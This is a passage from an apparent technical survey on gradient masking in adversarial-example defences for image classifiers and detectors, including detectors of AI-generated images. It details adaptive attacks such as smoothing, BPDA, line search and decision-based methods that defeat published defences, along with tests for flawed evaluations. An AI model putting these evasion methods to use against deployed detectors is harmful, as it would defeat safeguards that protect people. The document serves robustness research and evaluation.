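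Guo, Hu and colleagues (2021) had already noted in *MUTEN* that masking can arise naturally in deep networks, although Mahmood and colleagues believed they were the first to observe it in models without a defence. *MUTEN* makes several copies of the model, randomly alters 1% to 4% of the weights or units in each layer of the copies, and averages the gradients over the original and the copies. This needs no retraining, and five copies were usually enough. It raised the success rates of four standard attacks by up to 45 percentage points, although at very small budgets it sometimes did no better than attacking the original alone.

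### Jagged surfaces

The k-Winners-Take-All defence was designed to make gradients useless by changing the activation function. Each layer keeps only its k largest outputs, a tenth of them in the version tested, and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are kept, and this makes the logits jump. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss near clean images and found flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, even for changes of at most 0.1%. The gradient is accurate within each stretch but gives no information about the loss past the next jump. When they ran PGD for 400 steps, the loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance.

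The jumps don't remove the overall trend, and an attacker can recover it by smoothing. Tramèr and colleagues estimated an average gradient from 20,000 copies of the image with random noise of standard deviation 8/255, and repeated this for 100 steps, using two million noisy copies per image. The designers had claimed 13.1% accuracy under attack for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with the new activation and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. The attack reduced these to 0% and 0.16%, so the second network kept almost none of the protection that adversarial training normally gives.

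The paper is unclear about how the attack did the averaging. Its formula averages the gradients from backpropagation, but its text proposes estimating the gradient from the model's outputs alone. With n random directions u_j and a noise level σ, the second method computes

( 1 / 2σn ) · Σ u_j · [ L(x + σu_j) − L(x − σu_j) ]

Averaging slopes and comparing loss values can give very different answers. If the loss is a staircase with flat steps that rises by 1 every 0.1 units of distance, the slope on every step is zero, so averaging slopes gives zero. But the loss half a unit ahead is 10 higher than the loss half a unit behind, which gives the true trend of 10 per unit. In a k-Winners-Take-All network, the stretches between jumps are not perfectly flat, so averaged gradients may have been enough there.

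### Scores computed from gradients

Some detectors use the classifier's gradient as evidence. Many attacks stop close to a class boundary, where the output changes quickly, so a large gradient may indicate tampering. *GraN* (2020) measures the size of the loss gradient with respect to the network's weights, layer by layer. *AdvCheck* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2023) uses the derivative of the predicted class's logit with respect to the outputs of one hidden layer. It reports values up to a thousand times larger for adversarial images than for clean ones. It trains its detector without any real attacks, using clean images with random noise added until the classifier mislabels them.

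Gradient size is not always a reliable sign of an adversarial image, even against static attacks. *Gradient Similarity* (2018) reports larger gradients on adversarial images for every attack it tested except BIM-B, which produced smaller ones. BIM-B keeps perturbing the image after the label has changed, so the model becomes confident in the wrong label, and that confidence shrinks the loss gradient.

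An adaptive attacker must lower a score that is itself a gradient, and so needs a second derivative. Most convolutional networks use the activation function ReLU(u) = max(u, 0), which has a slope of 1 for positive u and 0 for negative u. Around almost any image there is a small region in which no unit switches between the two. Within it, each unit simply passes on its input or outputs zero, so every layer is a linear function plus a constant, and so is the whole stack:

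Z(x) = A·x + c

The gradient of a logit is one row of the matrix A, which is constant throughout the region. All second derivatives of the logits are therefore zero, except at the points where a unit switches.

A score based on the size of a logit's gradient can therefore change only in jumps, when the image enters a region with a different A. Automatic differentiation misses these jumps and returns a slope of zero. This applies to AdvCheck's score on a ReLU network, which depends only on which of the later units are active. The detector term in a weighted sum would then have no effect on the search, and the detector would look impossible to evade.

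The attacker can use a smooth activation in place of ReLU when computing the gradient. A common choice is softplus:

s(u) = log(1 + e^(βu)) / β

Softplus is nearly identical to ReLU away from zero but bends gradually, and a larger β makes the bend sharper. Consider a network with one input and the logit Z = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 1). Its slope is 1 between 0 and 1, and 3 above 1. If the detector rejects slopes above 2, it rejects x = 1.2, and the attacker only has to move the input below 1. But the slope is constant around 1.2, so its derivative is zero and doesn't show the attacker which way to move. With softplus in place of ReLU and β = 5, the slope at 1.2 is about 2.46 and falls at a rate of about 2 as x decreases, which sends the attack towards 1. With β = 100 the rate is about 4 × 10^(−7), because the bend is so sharp that it barely affects the slope at x = 1.2. As in BPDA, the attacker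 should use softplus only for the gradient and check the result on the real network.

Scores based on the loss are easier to attack. With two classes, the gradient of the loss for the predicted label y is

∇L = (1 − p_y) · (∇Z_other − ∇Z_y)

In a ReLU network, the second factor, the logits' slopes, is constant within a region, but the first changes smoothly with the image. The attacker's gradient therefore omits changes in the slopes but still reflects the fact that greater confidence lowers the score. *GraN* instead computes its score from derivatives with respect to the weights. For a single unit with output w·x, the derivative with respect to w is x, which varies with the input, so the zero-derivative argument does not apply.

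*Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) tests a detector of this kind against an adaptive attack. The detector rejected CIFAR-10 images on which the classifier's outputs had a gradient larger than 2.45. It caught 96% of PGD images and all images from Carlini and Wagner's attack, and rejected 6% of clean images. Modifying Carlini and Wagner's attack to penalize the squared gradient of the loss cut detection to 22%, but raised the median L2 distance from 0.34 to 0.81.

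The attack evaded the detector in 78% of cases at more than twice the distance. It penalised the loss gradient, but the detector measured the gradient of the outputs, so the attack may have worked largely by increasing the classifier's confidence. If the attack missed changes in the logits' slopes, one using a smooth substitute could succeed with a smaller change, and 0.81 would overstate the detector's strength.

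### A detector that counts attack steps

*Turning a Weakness into a Strength* (Hu and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector that applies two tests to every image. The first adds Gaussian noise and rejects the image if the classifier's probabilities change too much. The second attacks the image and rejects it if changing its label takes too many gradient steps. A clean image usually passes both, since random noise hardly affects it but a deliberate attack quickly changes its label. An adversarial image just past the decision boundary fails the first test, and one far past it fails the second.

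The step count is a whole number produced by a loop of gradient calculations, so it has no useful derivative. In their adaptive attack, Hu and colleagues replaced the count with two terms that measure the classifier's loss after one more gradient step, and used BPDA to differentiate them. They added these to a term for fooling the classifier and another for stability under noise. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the classification term overwhelmed the other three, which had no weights of their own. They concluded that BPDA works only for functions that are already almost differentiable, such as rounding, and not for an entire attack loop.

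The code's version of PGD was unusual because it moved the image by the raw gradient instead of the gradient's sign. The gradient of cross-entropy can be as large as 1 near a boundary and 10^(−5) or less when the classifier is confident, so images classified with confidence barely moved. At a budget of 0.1, this attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with a loss on the logits, a far wider gap than usual. The detector's own loop also used the raw gradient, so its step count was a poor measure of the distance to the boundary.

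Tramèr and colleagues' attack needs no derivative of the detector. It first runs 100 steps of ordinary PGD to get a confidently misclassified image x′, then searches along the straight line back to the clean image x:

x_α = α·x′ + (1 − α)·x

If x_α is stable under noise but needs too many steps, it is too far past the boundary, and the attack should lower α. If it needs few steps but is unstable, the attack should raise α. The paper prints these two updates the wrong way round for this definition of x_α. Halving the interval each time soon finds a value that passes both tests, if there is one. If an image fails both, the attack starts again from a new x′. The halving matters because the right α was sometimes below 0.0001, and an earlier version that tried 1,000 values between 0 and 1 missed such cases. The attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector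 caught none of the images.

### Attacks that use no gradients

Masking gives no protection against an attacker who only compares outputs. Score-based attacks query the model at nearby points and estimate the gradient from the differences, as in the formula for jagged surfaces. The attacker can space the points far enough apart to span a flat region. Tramèr and colleagues describe a network that rounds its logits very finely, which makes every gradient zero. Differences between its outputs still show the attacker which direction to move the input.

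Decision-based attacks need only the final label. They start from an image that already fools the model and move it towards the source image in small steps, discarding any step after which it no longer does. Against a detector, the attacker can start from a clean image of another class, which the detector normally accepts, and keep only steps after which the image is still misclassified and still accepted. This works in principle for any detector, including one built from votes or trees. Tramèr and colleagues report that such attacks can match gradient-based ones if they run until they stop improving.

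Measuring the slope separately for every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image takes 6,144 queries per step, although sampling random directions can give a rougher estimate with fewer. Randomness in the defence also makes single comparisons unreliable. ME-Net withstood both kinds of attack in its designers' tests, but this is weak evidence of robustness because both do poorly against random defences unless the attacker averages many queries.

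Attackers can also craft adversarial images on a substitute model and transfer them to the defended one. The k-Winners-Take-All paper called this the strongest attack available without gradients. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, saying that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time. A defence that claims less than about 50% accuracy can therefore survive such a test without being robust.

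### Masking in detectors of AI-generated images

Unlike the detectors above, detectors of AI-generated images classify pictures as real or synthetic. An attacker alters a synthetic picture slightly to make it pass as real. Diao, Zhai and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerabilities in AI-generated Image Detection*, found signs of gradient masking in these detectors too. They compared PGD with a nearly identical attack that starts from the unaltered image instead of a random point nearby, running both for ten steps with a budget of 8/255. On CNNSpot, a convolutional detector trained on one generator's images, PGD succeeded 78.3% of the time and the other attack only 52.1%.

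They examined the gradients for 500 attacked images and found that most entries from the attack without a random start were close to zero. A third attack, which also carries over part of each step to the next, began with the same weakness. Giving it a random start raised its average success from 40.4% to 58.6% on images transferred from CNNSpot to seven other detectors. Their own attack averages gradients over random changes to the image's frequencies, much as EOT does, and succeeded against CNNSpot 98.9% of the time.

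Diao and colleagues conclude that many such detectors rely on masking, but they measured gradients only on CNNSpot. Saturation is a likely cause of the masking, because these detectors, like the ballot classifiers, separate two classes with very high confidence. Computing the attack's loss on the logits would test this directly. A random start is less dependable, since Mahmood and colleagues warn that zero gradients can return after the first step.

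Diao and colleagues also attacked LGrad, which detects synthetic images using the gradients of a pretrained network. They used images altered to fool CNNSpot, without using LGrad's own gradients. The altered synthetic images also fooled LGrad 85.8% of the time, but real images altered to look synthetic did so only 14.6% of the time.

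## Tests that reveal gradient masking

When an attack fails, either no adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget or the attack missed one. Evaluators therefore have to test the attack as well as the defence. Many of the tests compare two attacks, one of which should logically do better than the other. If it does worse, it has missed adversarial examples.

### Five warning signs

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* listed several symptoms of gradient masking in 2018, and Carlini and colleagues included them in a longer checklist a year later.

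One symptom of gradient masking is that a one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one such as PGD. The one-step attack changes every pixel value by the full budget in the direction of the gradient's sign. PGD can move in the same direction and then adjust in later steps, so it should succeed at least as often. If it doesn't, it is probably stuck or has a badly chosen step size. A higher success rate for PGD doesn't rule out masking, because PGD can beat the one-step attack even on a badly masked network. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, tested a CIFAR-10 network trained only on one-step attacks. Its accuracy was 71% on clean images and 77% under a one-step attack, but 0% under PGD.

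Gradient-free attacks should not beat gradient-based ones, since an attacker who has the gradients can ignore them. If an attack that uses only the model's outputs succeeds where PGD fails, the defence is probably masking its gradients. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the attacks image by image, because averages can hide such cases. The simplest version of this test uses random guessing. Trying 100,000 random points within the perturbation budget should not find an adversarial example that PGD missed. But a gradient-free attack can also fail for other reasons, such as too few queries or randomness in the defence, so its failure does not rule out gradient masking.

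An attacker with no limit on perturbation size can turn every image the same grey, which leaves the classifier nothing to distinguish. An unlimited attack that doesn't fully succeed is therefore inadequate, but its settings may be at fault. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) ran unlimited attacks on six published robust classifiers, and every attack failed on at least 2 of 10 images. One of the six classifiers was a 2019 defence by Yair Carmon and colleagues. When Gomes attacked it using ordinary PGD with no limit, its accuracy fell to 0%.

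An attack's success rate should also rise with the budget. If it falls, as in Lapid and colleagues' tests, the attack is missing adversarial examples at the larger budgets. Even if it rises, the attack may still fall well short of the best possible result at every budget.

Finally, if doubling the number of steps or restarts still raises the success rate, the evaluator stopped too early. Pintor and colleagues re-tested an ensemble defence whose designers had used 10 PGD steps and reported 48% accuracy, and found that accuracy fell to 0% with 100 steps. However, a success rate that has stopped rising may only mean that the attack is stuck, because extra steps have no effect when the gradient is zero.

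Gomes's results show how much these checks can miss. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255 unless stated otherwise. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, is the reference.

| Training method | Clean | One-step | PGD | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, unlimited | Gradient-free | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.5% | 43% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
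| On PGD examples (8/255) | 66% | 35% | 29.5% | 8% | 0% | 39% | 27.5% |
| On one-step examples (16/255) | 71% | 77% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Gradient clipping | 93% | 54% | 11.5% | 4% | 0% | 41% | 0% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.5% | 76% | 73.5% | 70% | 4% | 73% | 39% |
| Feature Scatter | 87% | 71.5% | 67.5% | 61.5% | 0% | 67% | 39% |

The last two rows show published defences. Adversarial Interpolation kept 4% accuracy against an unlimited attack, which reveals gradient masking. The masking in Feature Scatter is harder to detect. PGD beat the one-step attack, did better with a larger budget, succeeded every time without a limit and came within half a point of the gradient-free attack. Yet the 67.5% accuracy measured under PGD overstated the network's robustness by at least 28 points.

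Carlini and colleagues warned that their checklist was neither necessary nor sufficient for a sound evaluation. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that researchers had nevertheless come to treat the 2018 symptoms as a sufficient test. *Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity* (2024) reasons much as those researchers did when it concludes that a defence that sets some internal values to zero does not mask gradients. Its evidence is that the defence passed checks with transferred images and gradient-free attacks, and that certified robustness improved in most settings.

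### Plotting the loss

A loss-surface plot shows how the loss changes around one image. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) plots the loss along the gradient and a random direction perpendicular to it, and takes a smooth surface as a sign that there is no masking. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) plots the loss against the size of a one-step attack. A straight line means that the gradient at the clean image still predicts the loss some distance from that image.

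Gomes found three typical shapes for the loss along the gradient direction. In an undefended network the loss rises quickly and stays high, and in a robust one it rises slowly. In a masked network it rises sharply close to the image and then drops, so a one-step attack lands beyond the peak.

A jagged loss-surface plot is good evidence of masking, but a smooth one is weak evidence against it, because the plot covers only two of the thousands of directions in which an image can change. A saturated classifier also produces a smooth plot, because its loss is flat.

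Gomes also tried to replace the picture with a number, the cosine similarity between the changes made by a one-step attack and by PGD. It was 0.72 for the network trained on PGD examples and 0.07 for the one trained on one-step examples at 16/255. But the ordinary network, which PGD defeated completely, scored 0.06. A low value therefore shows that the loss curves sharply, which also happens in networks with no apparent robustness.

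### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues look for problems inside the attack itself. They define six indicators, each with a suggested remedy.

| Indicator | When it triggers | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or its computation returns an error | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, over 100 random points very close to the image | EOT |
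| Silent success | The attack passes through an adversarial example but returns a different image | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last 10 steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or a different step size |
| Transfer failure | The result fools the substitute model but not the real one | Include the whole defence in the loss |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

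Silent success is a programming error that makes a defence look stronger even though the attack has already beaten it. Pintor and colleagues found this error in the PGD code of four widely used attack libraries.

The indicators also help to repair an attack. Deep Neural Rejection, a detector that adds an extra class for adversarial images, kept 75% accuracy under its designers' attack. The indicators showed that the attack had not converged on any image and sometimes got trapped in the rejection class. Running the attack for more steps, with a loss that steers away from that class, cut accuracy to 3%. Pintor and colleagues point out that the indicators cover only known failures, so an attack that triggers none of them may still be too weak.

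### AutoAttack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack so that evaluators would not have to tune an attack for each defence. AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any succeeds.

Two of the four use a version of PGD that sets its own step size, called APGD. It starts with steps of twice the budget. At fixed checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and then continues from the best image so far. One version maximises cross-entropy. The other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which in its untargeted form is

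DLR = −( Z_y − largest other logit ) / ( Z_(1) − Z_(3) )

where Z_(1) and Z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 5 and the others have 3 and 0, the DLR is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 0) = −0.4. Multiplying all three logits by 100 leaves it at −0.4, whereas the gradient of cross-entropy would vanish in 32-bit arithmetic. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant and tries nine wrong classes in turn.

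The third attack, FAB, targets nine wrong classes and looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary into each one. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries.

Croce and Hein ran the set of attacks on 49 non-random models in 2020. It gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one model, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13. The set needed different kinds of attack because single attacks sometimes failed badly. On one defence by Tianyu Pang and colleagues, APGD left 89.5% accuracy with the cross-entropy loss and 0% with the DLR loss. On an adversarially trained k-Winners-Take-All network, FAB never succeeded, while Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.4%.

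AutoAttack's four attacks together left that network with 18.5% accuracy, but Tramèr and colleagues' smoothing attack had reduced an adversarially trained network of this type to 0.16%. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test. It is also designed for classifiers. When Pintor and colleagues ran APGD on one of the detection tests in *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, APGD with cross-entropy loss left 3% accuracy, but APGD with DLR loss left 68% because it could not avoid rejection.

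### A front end that defeats AutoAttack

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, found a simple way to produce models whose robustness AutoAttack greatly overestimates. They froze a trained classifier and placed a small denoising network, the front end, before it. The front end is fully differentiable and has a skip connection, which lets the image bypass its layers and normally helps gradients flow. They trained the front end on adversarial examples for at most one pass through the data, at a very low learning rate, so it barely altered the images.

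They then combined three such models into a randomised ensemble, which picks one at random for every prediction or gradient. Against AutoAttack, the best ensembles kept 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 54% on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and 63% on ImageNet. The top scores at the time on RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, were 71.1%, 42.7% and 59.6%. The margins over those scores are uncertain because the samples were small, with 500 images for each CIFAR dataset and 200 for ImageNet. The adaptive attack reduced the ensembles' accuracy to 5%, 3% and 0%, which is too large a drop to be explained by sample size.

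The adaptive attack was BPDA with the identity function, which closely approximates the front end.

The CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, separate the effect of the front end from that of the randomness. Each figure is accuracy under attack.

| Model | PGD | Square Attack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0% | 1% | not run |
| One network with front end | 88% | 1% | 0% |
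| Three networks, chosen at random | 2% | 76% | not run |
| Three with front ends, chosen at random | 89% | 74% | 3% |

Of the two attacks, the front end blocks only PGD and the randomness blocks only Square Attack. Square Attack checks whether a change to the image has raised the loss, but the loss also changes if the second query goes to a different network. The randomness affects PGD less because the three ordinary networks share an architecture, and PGD finds images that fool all three.

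The models passed the check for missing or broken gradients, which is unsurprising because every component is differentiable. Boytsov and colleagues traced the gradients of a larger network and found no infinite or undefined values, and only 10% to 30% of entries were close to zero. The gradients were of ordinary size but pointed in unhelpful directions, which a size check cannot detect.

The comparison with gradient-free attacks gave mixed results. It exposed masking in the single models, whose accuracy was about 1% under Square Attack but 88% under PGD. The ensemble in the table also showed a gap, with 64% accuracy under a version of PGD that estimates gradients from outputs and 89% under ordinary PGD. But the gap almost disappeared when the researchers built an ensemble on adversarially trained classifiers. Accuracy was 92.4% under AutoAttack's gradient attacks, and adding Square Attack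 lowered it only to 90.8%, or 8 more images out of 500. However, adversarial images transferred from the classifiers without front ends reduced accuracy to 18.2%.

The models with front ends failed the budget test. Their accuracy declined slowly and stayed above zero even when the attacker could set every pixel to any value. An evaluator who plotted accuracy against the budget would have had reason to suspect gradient masking, but one who ran AutoAttack only at the usual budget would not. AutoAttack's version for randomised defences would not have helped much, since it contains only gradient attacks.

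### Planting an adversarial example

In all of these tests, the evaluator does not know whether there is an adversarial example to find. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by creating an adversarial example and checking whether the attack finds it.

For each clean image, they usually draw 999 random images from inside the permitted region and one from a corner, where every pixel value has changed by the full budget. They replace only the last layer of the defended network, training the new layer to put the clean image and the 999 others in one class and the corner image in the other. If it separates them perfectly, the corner image is an adversarial example by construction. They then shift the boundary very close to the corner image, so that few other images count as adversarial, and run the attack originally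 used to evaluate the defence. The attack passes if it succeeds for at least 95% of the clean images.

The earlier layers stay the same, so any masking they cause will obstruct this search too. Zimmermann and colleagues also rescale the new layer to match the range of the original logits, which preserves problems such as saturation.

The original attacks on 11 of 13 published defences failed the test. One of these attacks, used against a 2021 defence by Anindya Sarkar and colleagues, found an adversarial example for only 4% of images because a bug in the code kept updating some of the network's internal statistics during the attack. Fixing the bug and raising the number of steps from 20 to 75 gave the attack a perfect score on the test and cut the defence's accuracy from a claimed 60% to 1% or less.

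Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In the evaluation of Feature Scatter, random guessing already succeeded on more than 75% of images, so the test was too easy to reveal anything. In the other, the attack moved images away from the predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The two-class network makes no mistakes on clean images, so the test could not expose this error.

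An attack can also fail the test and still break a defence, as four did, including the attack by Bryniarski and colleagues on the honeypot detector. The adversarial images these attacks found are real, and failing the test only suggests that a stronger attack could find more. But a claim of robustness depends on the attack used to evaluate the defence, so it loses its evidence if that attack fails the test.

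### Checking an attack on a detector

For a detector, evaluators need a joint success rate such as SR@5, because separate rates for the classifier and the detector do not determine how many images fool both. If half of the images fool the classifier and half pass the detector, the joint success rate could be anything from 0% to 50%.

The warning signs then apply to this joint rate, but the argument that an unlimited attack must succeed can no longer rely on a uniform grey image, because the detector may reject it. The attacker can instead replace the original image with a clean one from another class that the detector accepts, so the joint rate should still reach 100%.

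Plotting the classifier's loss and the detector's score separately at every step also helps, because their sum can hide why an attack fails. If the detector's score never moves, its gradient may be zero. If it rises whenever the classifier's loss falls, the two goals conflict. If one condition keeps improving long after the attack has met it, the problem is perturbation waste.

Zimmermann and colleagues adapted the planted-example test to detectors in two versions. In the regular version, they redraw the corner image until the detector accepts it, so that at least one image meets both conditions. For feature-matching attacks, they also supply accepted images from outside the permitted region as guides.

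An attack that ignores the detector might still pass this version, because the detector was tuned for a different task and may reject few of the images nearby. The inverted version therefore plants an image that the detector rejects, and the attack must find an image that changes the label and triggers the alarm. An adequate attack has to pass both versions. (The paper's pseudocode states the detector's condition the wrong way round, but the main text has it right.)

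Zimmermann and colleagues applied their test to the original attacks on three detectors, at a false positive rate of 5%, and all three attacks failed. The detectors were the odds test, the honeypots and one by Puyudi Yang and colleagues. Nobody had published a break of the third, and its designers had attacked only the classifier. That attack scored 26% on the regular version of Zimmermann's test and 63% on the inverted version. Zimmermann and colleagues replaced it with PGD on a loss that combined misclassification with feature matching. The new attack scored 99% and reduced the defence's accuracy from a reported 99% to below 12%.

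## What combining several detectors adds

Adaptive attacks have broken most individual detectors. Since 2017, researchers have proposed running several at once in the hope that no image fools them all, but few have attacked these ensembles with full knowledge of the defence.

### The case for several detectors

Suppose the defender rejects an image if any detector flags it. The ensemble then accepts only the images that every detector accepts. Adding a detector without changing the others can only shrink this set or leave it unchanged, so the smallest change that fools the whole system either stays the same or grows.

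Combining detectors catches many more attacks if the detectors miss different ones. If three detectors each catch 70% of attacks and their errors are independent, all three miss only 2.7% (0.3³). If they miss the same attacks, the ensemble still misses 30%.

Experiments with static attacks give some support for combining detectors. Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2021), in *Unity is strength*, combined three detectors that use the classifier's hidden layers. Any two of them caught mostly the same adversarial images, but each also caught a substantial number that the other missed. The ensemble had the best AUC in 22 of 24 combinations of network, dataset and attack. In one of the harder cases, on CIFAR-10, its AUC was 89.4%, compared with 85.2% for the best single detector.

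Craighero and colleagues expected that an attacker would struggle to fool such different detectors at once, but did not test this. In *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks*, Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida (2024) similarly suggest that redundancy could make adaptive attacks "prohibitively expensive", but leave the question to future work. In their experiments, the attacker knows the classifier but nothing about the defence. All four of their detectors use only the classifier's logits, so an attacker who matched the logits of a clean image would fool all four as easily as one.

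In *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics*, Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy (2023) ran adaptive attacks only on a single detector. Their classifier is a residual network, in which each block adds a correction to its input. The detector records the size and direction of every correction and passes them to a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The best version uses two forests, one trained on all images and one trained only on images with the predicted label, and rejects an image if either forest flags it. Karkar and colleagues argue that having to fool both forests would constrain an attacker further.

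Two attacks targeted the general forest alone, both starting from images that fooled the classifier but not the detector. One used only the system's decisions, with at most 10,000 queries per image. It got 16.5% of 1,700 images past the detector on an ordinary network, and 6.8% on a network trained to make adversarial images easier to detect. The other searched for a set of features that the forest would accept and then altered the image to produce them. It succeeded 14% of the time on the specially trained network.

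These attacks are weak, as Karkar and colleagues partly concede when they say that an attack designed for random forests would probably do better. The second attack may also have found features that no nearby image could produce. The features of a real clean image would be a more reliable target, and a close match would probably fool both forests, since they use the same features. Vashagh and Razavi-Far recommend attacking each detector directly, and by that standard the security of the pair is untested.

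### False alarms and voting rules

If three detectors each have a 5% false positive rate and their false alarms are independent, a clean image has an 85.7% chance (0.95³) of passing all three. A defence that rejects every image flagged by at least one detector therefore rejects 14.3% of clean images. To bring this down to 5%, the defender has to lower each detector's false positive rate to about 1.7%.

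The table compares three rules, again assuming independent false alarms. The second column applies to an image that all three detectors would otherwise catch.

| Rule for rejecting an image | Detectors the attacker must fool | Overall false positive rate with each at 5% | Rate for each that gives 5% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any alarm | 3 | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| At least two alarms | 2 | 0.7% | 13.5% |
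| All three alarms | 1 | 0.01% | 36.8% |

In practice, detectors' false alarms are rarely independent. Under the any-alarm rule, the overall false-alarm rate could be as low as 5% if the detectors all reject the same clean images, or as high as 15% if no two detectors reject the same one.

The argument that adding detectors can only shrink the accepted region holds only while the thresholds stay fixed. Suppose an adversarial image scores higher than 97% of clean images on one of three detectors and has typical scores on the other two. The first detector alone, at a 5% false positive rate, would reject it. But if each detector runs at 1.7% to keep the ensemble's combined rate at about 5% or less, the image passes. The odds test with ten noise sources had the same weakness.

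Papers use different rules for combining detectors. *ViTGuard* (2024), which protects image classifiers called vision transformers, rejects an image if either of its two detectors raises an alarm, and recommends this when the defender doesn't know which attack to expect. In its tests of detector pairs, *Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks* (2020) rejects an image only if both detectors raise an alarm. This keeps false alarms low, but the attacker only has to fool the weaker detector.

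When a system averages its detectors' scores, the number of detectors an attacker must fool isn't fixed. An attacker who can't fool one detector can compensate by lowering the others' scores. For example, if three detectors give an image probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 of being adversarial, the average is 0.4, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 accepts the image despite the first detector's high score.

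A poor detector can also spoil a weighted average. Craighero and colleagues combine detectors' scores using weights learned from examples of attacks. In one test on CIFAR-100, they learned the weights from a one-step attack and tested the ensemble on a different attack. Two of the detectors had AUCs of 98% and 96% on their own, but the third had 31%, and the ensemble's AUC was 60%.

Granese and colleagues choose the detectors' weights separately for each image. The weights give the combined probability whose largest divergence from any single detector's output is as small as possible. Because an image is either clean or adversarial, the result depends only on the detectors' highest and lowest probabilities. For outputs of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, a plain average gives 0.3 and their rule gives 0.5, so three fooled detectors lower the result less than they would lower an average.

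The hardest tests attacked each image in up to 13 ways and counted a success only if the detector caught every version. In one of these tests, the ensemble's AUC was 88.9%. An earlier detector based on image statistics scored 9.4%, or 33.8% with its best training setting. But the ensemble had to reject 41% of clean images to catch 95% of the attacks.

### Combined feature squeezing

In 2017, Warren He and colleagues tested three ensembles against an attacker with full knowledge of the defence. They used Carlini and Wagner's method to search for the smallest change to each input that would fool the defence, then compared the mean L2 distances between the original and altered inputs.

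One of the three was the detector from *Feature Squeezing*, which compares the classifier's outputs on an image and two simplified copies. One copy has fewer colour levels, which removes small changes to many pixels. In the other, each pixel takes the median value of a small neighbourhood, which removes large changes to a few pixels. In the version that He and colleagues attacked, the score is the largest L1 distance (the sum of absolute differences) between any two of the three sets of class probabilities. It ranges from 0 to 2.

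Taking the maximum score means that the combined detector raises an alarm whenever any one simplification's score exceeds a shared threshold. The designers chose this rule because they expected different simplifications to expose different attacks, but they noted that on a clean image the maximum comes from whichever simplification damages the image most. In a later version of their paper, keeping false alarms on MNIST below 5% required a threshold of 0.0005 for colour reduction alone and 0.0029 for the combined detector. The combined detector caught 98.2% of static attacks on MNIST, compared with 90.3% for the best single simplification. On CIFAR-10, the improvement was only from 83.6% to 84.5%.

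The attack by He and colleagues followed gradients through the original image and the smoothed copy. It left out the colour-reduced copy because rounding gives no useful gradient, but it kept only images whose full score, including that copy, was below the detection threshold. It succeeded on every image in both datasets.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Median smoothing alone | 1.57 | 0.205 |
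| Colour reduction alone | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Combined detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, the combination required 23% more distortion than colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10 it appeared to require 36% less (a distance of 0.601 rather than 0.945), which makes little sense if the attacks were equally good. An image that passes the combined detector must get similar probabilities with and without colour reduction. He and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3076, so colour reduction can change the label only if the wrong class led by less than 0.3076 before the reduction. Nearly any confident mistake that passes the combined detector therefore also fools the colour-reduced classifier. A good attack on colour reduction alone should have needed a distance of about 0.601 or less, so the attack used was far from optimal.

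The likely reason is the rounding. He and colleagues searched on a network without colour reduction, restarted from random points and kept any image that remained misclassified after rounding. They say in an appendix to the first version of the paper that they relied on the optimiser "stumbling across" such images. They also tried searching directly over rounded images, but on MNIST this raised the distance from 3.86 to 7.49. BPDA, which supplies a substitute gradient for rounding, did not appear until 2018. The 23% increase on MNIST is therefore unreliable too. A better attack might lower either distance, so the true increase could be larger or smaller.

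*Feature Squeezing* replies that He and colleagues attacked an earlier version of its detector with a threshold about 100 times too lenient. With the threshold at 0.0029 and a different MNIST classifier, the same attack succeeded on 68% of images when untargeted and on 44% or 24% when targeted, depending on how the target was chosen. The paper also objects that many of the altered digits were unrecognisable. When the changes were clipped to 0.3 per pixel, at most 1% succeeded. This is a poor test, though, because the attack searched for changes without that limit, and one that respected it from the start would probably do better.

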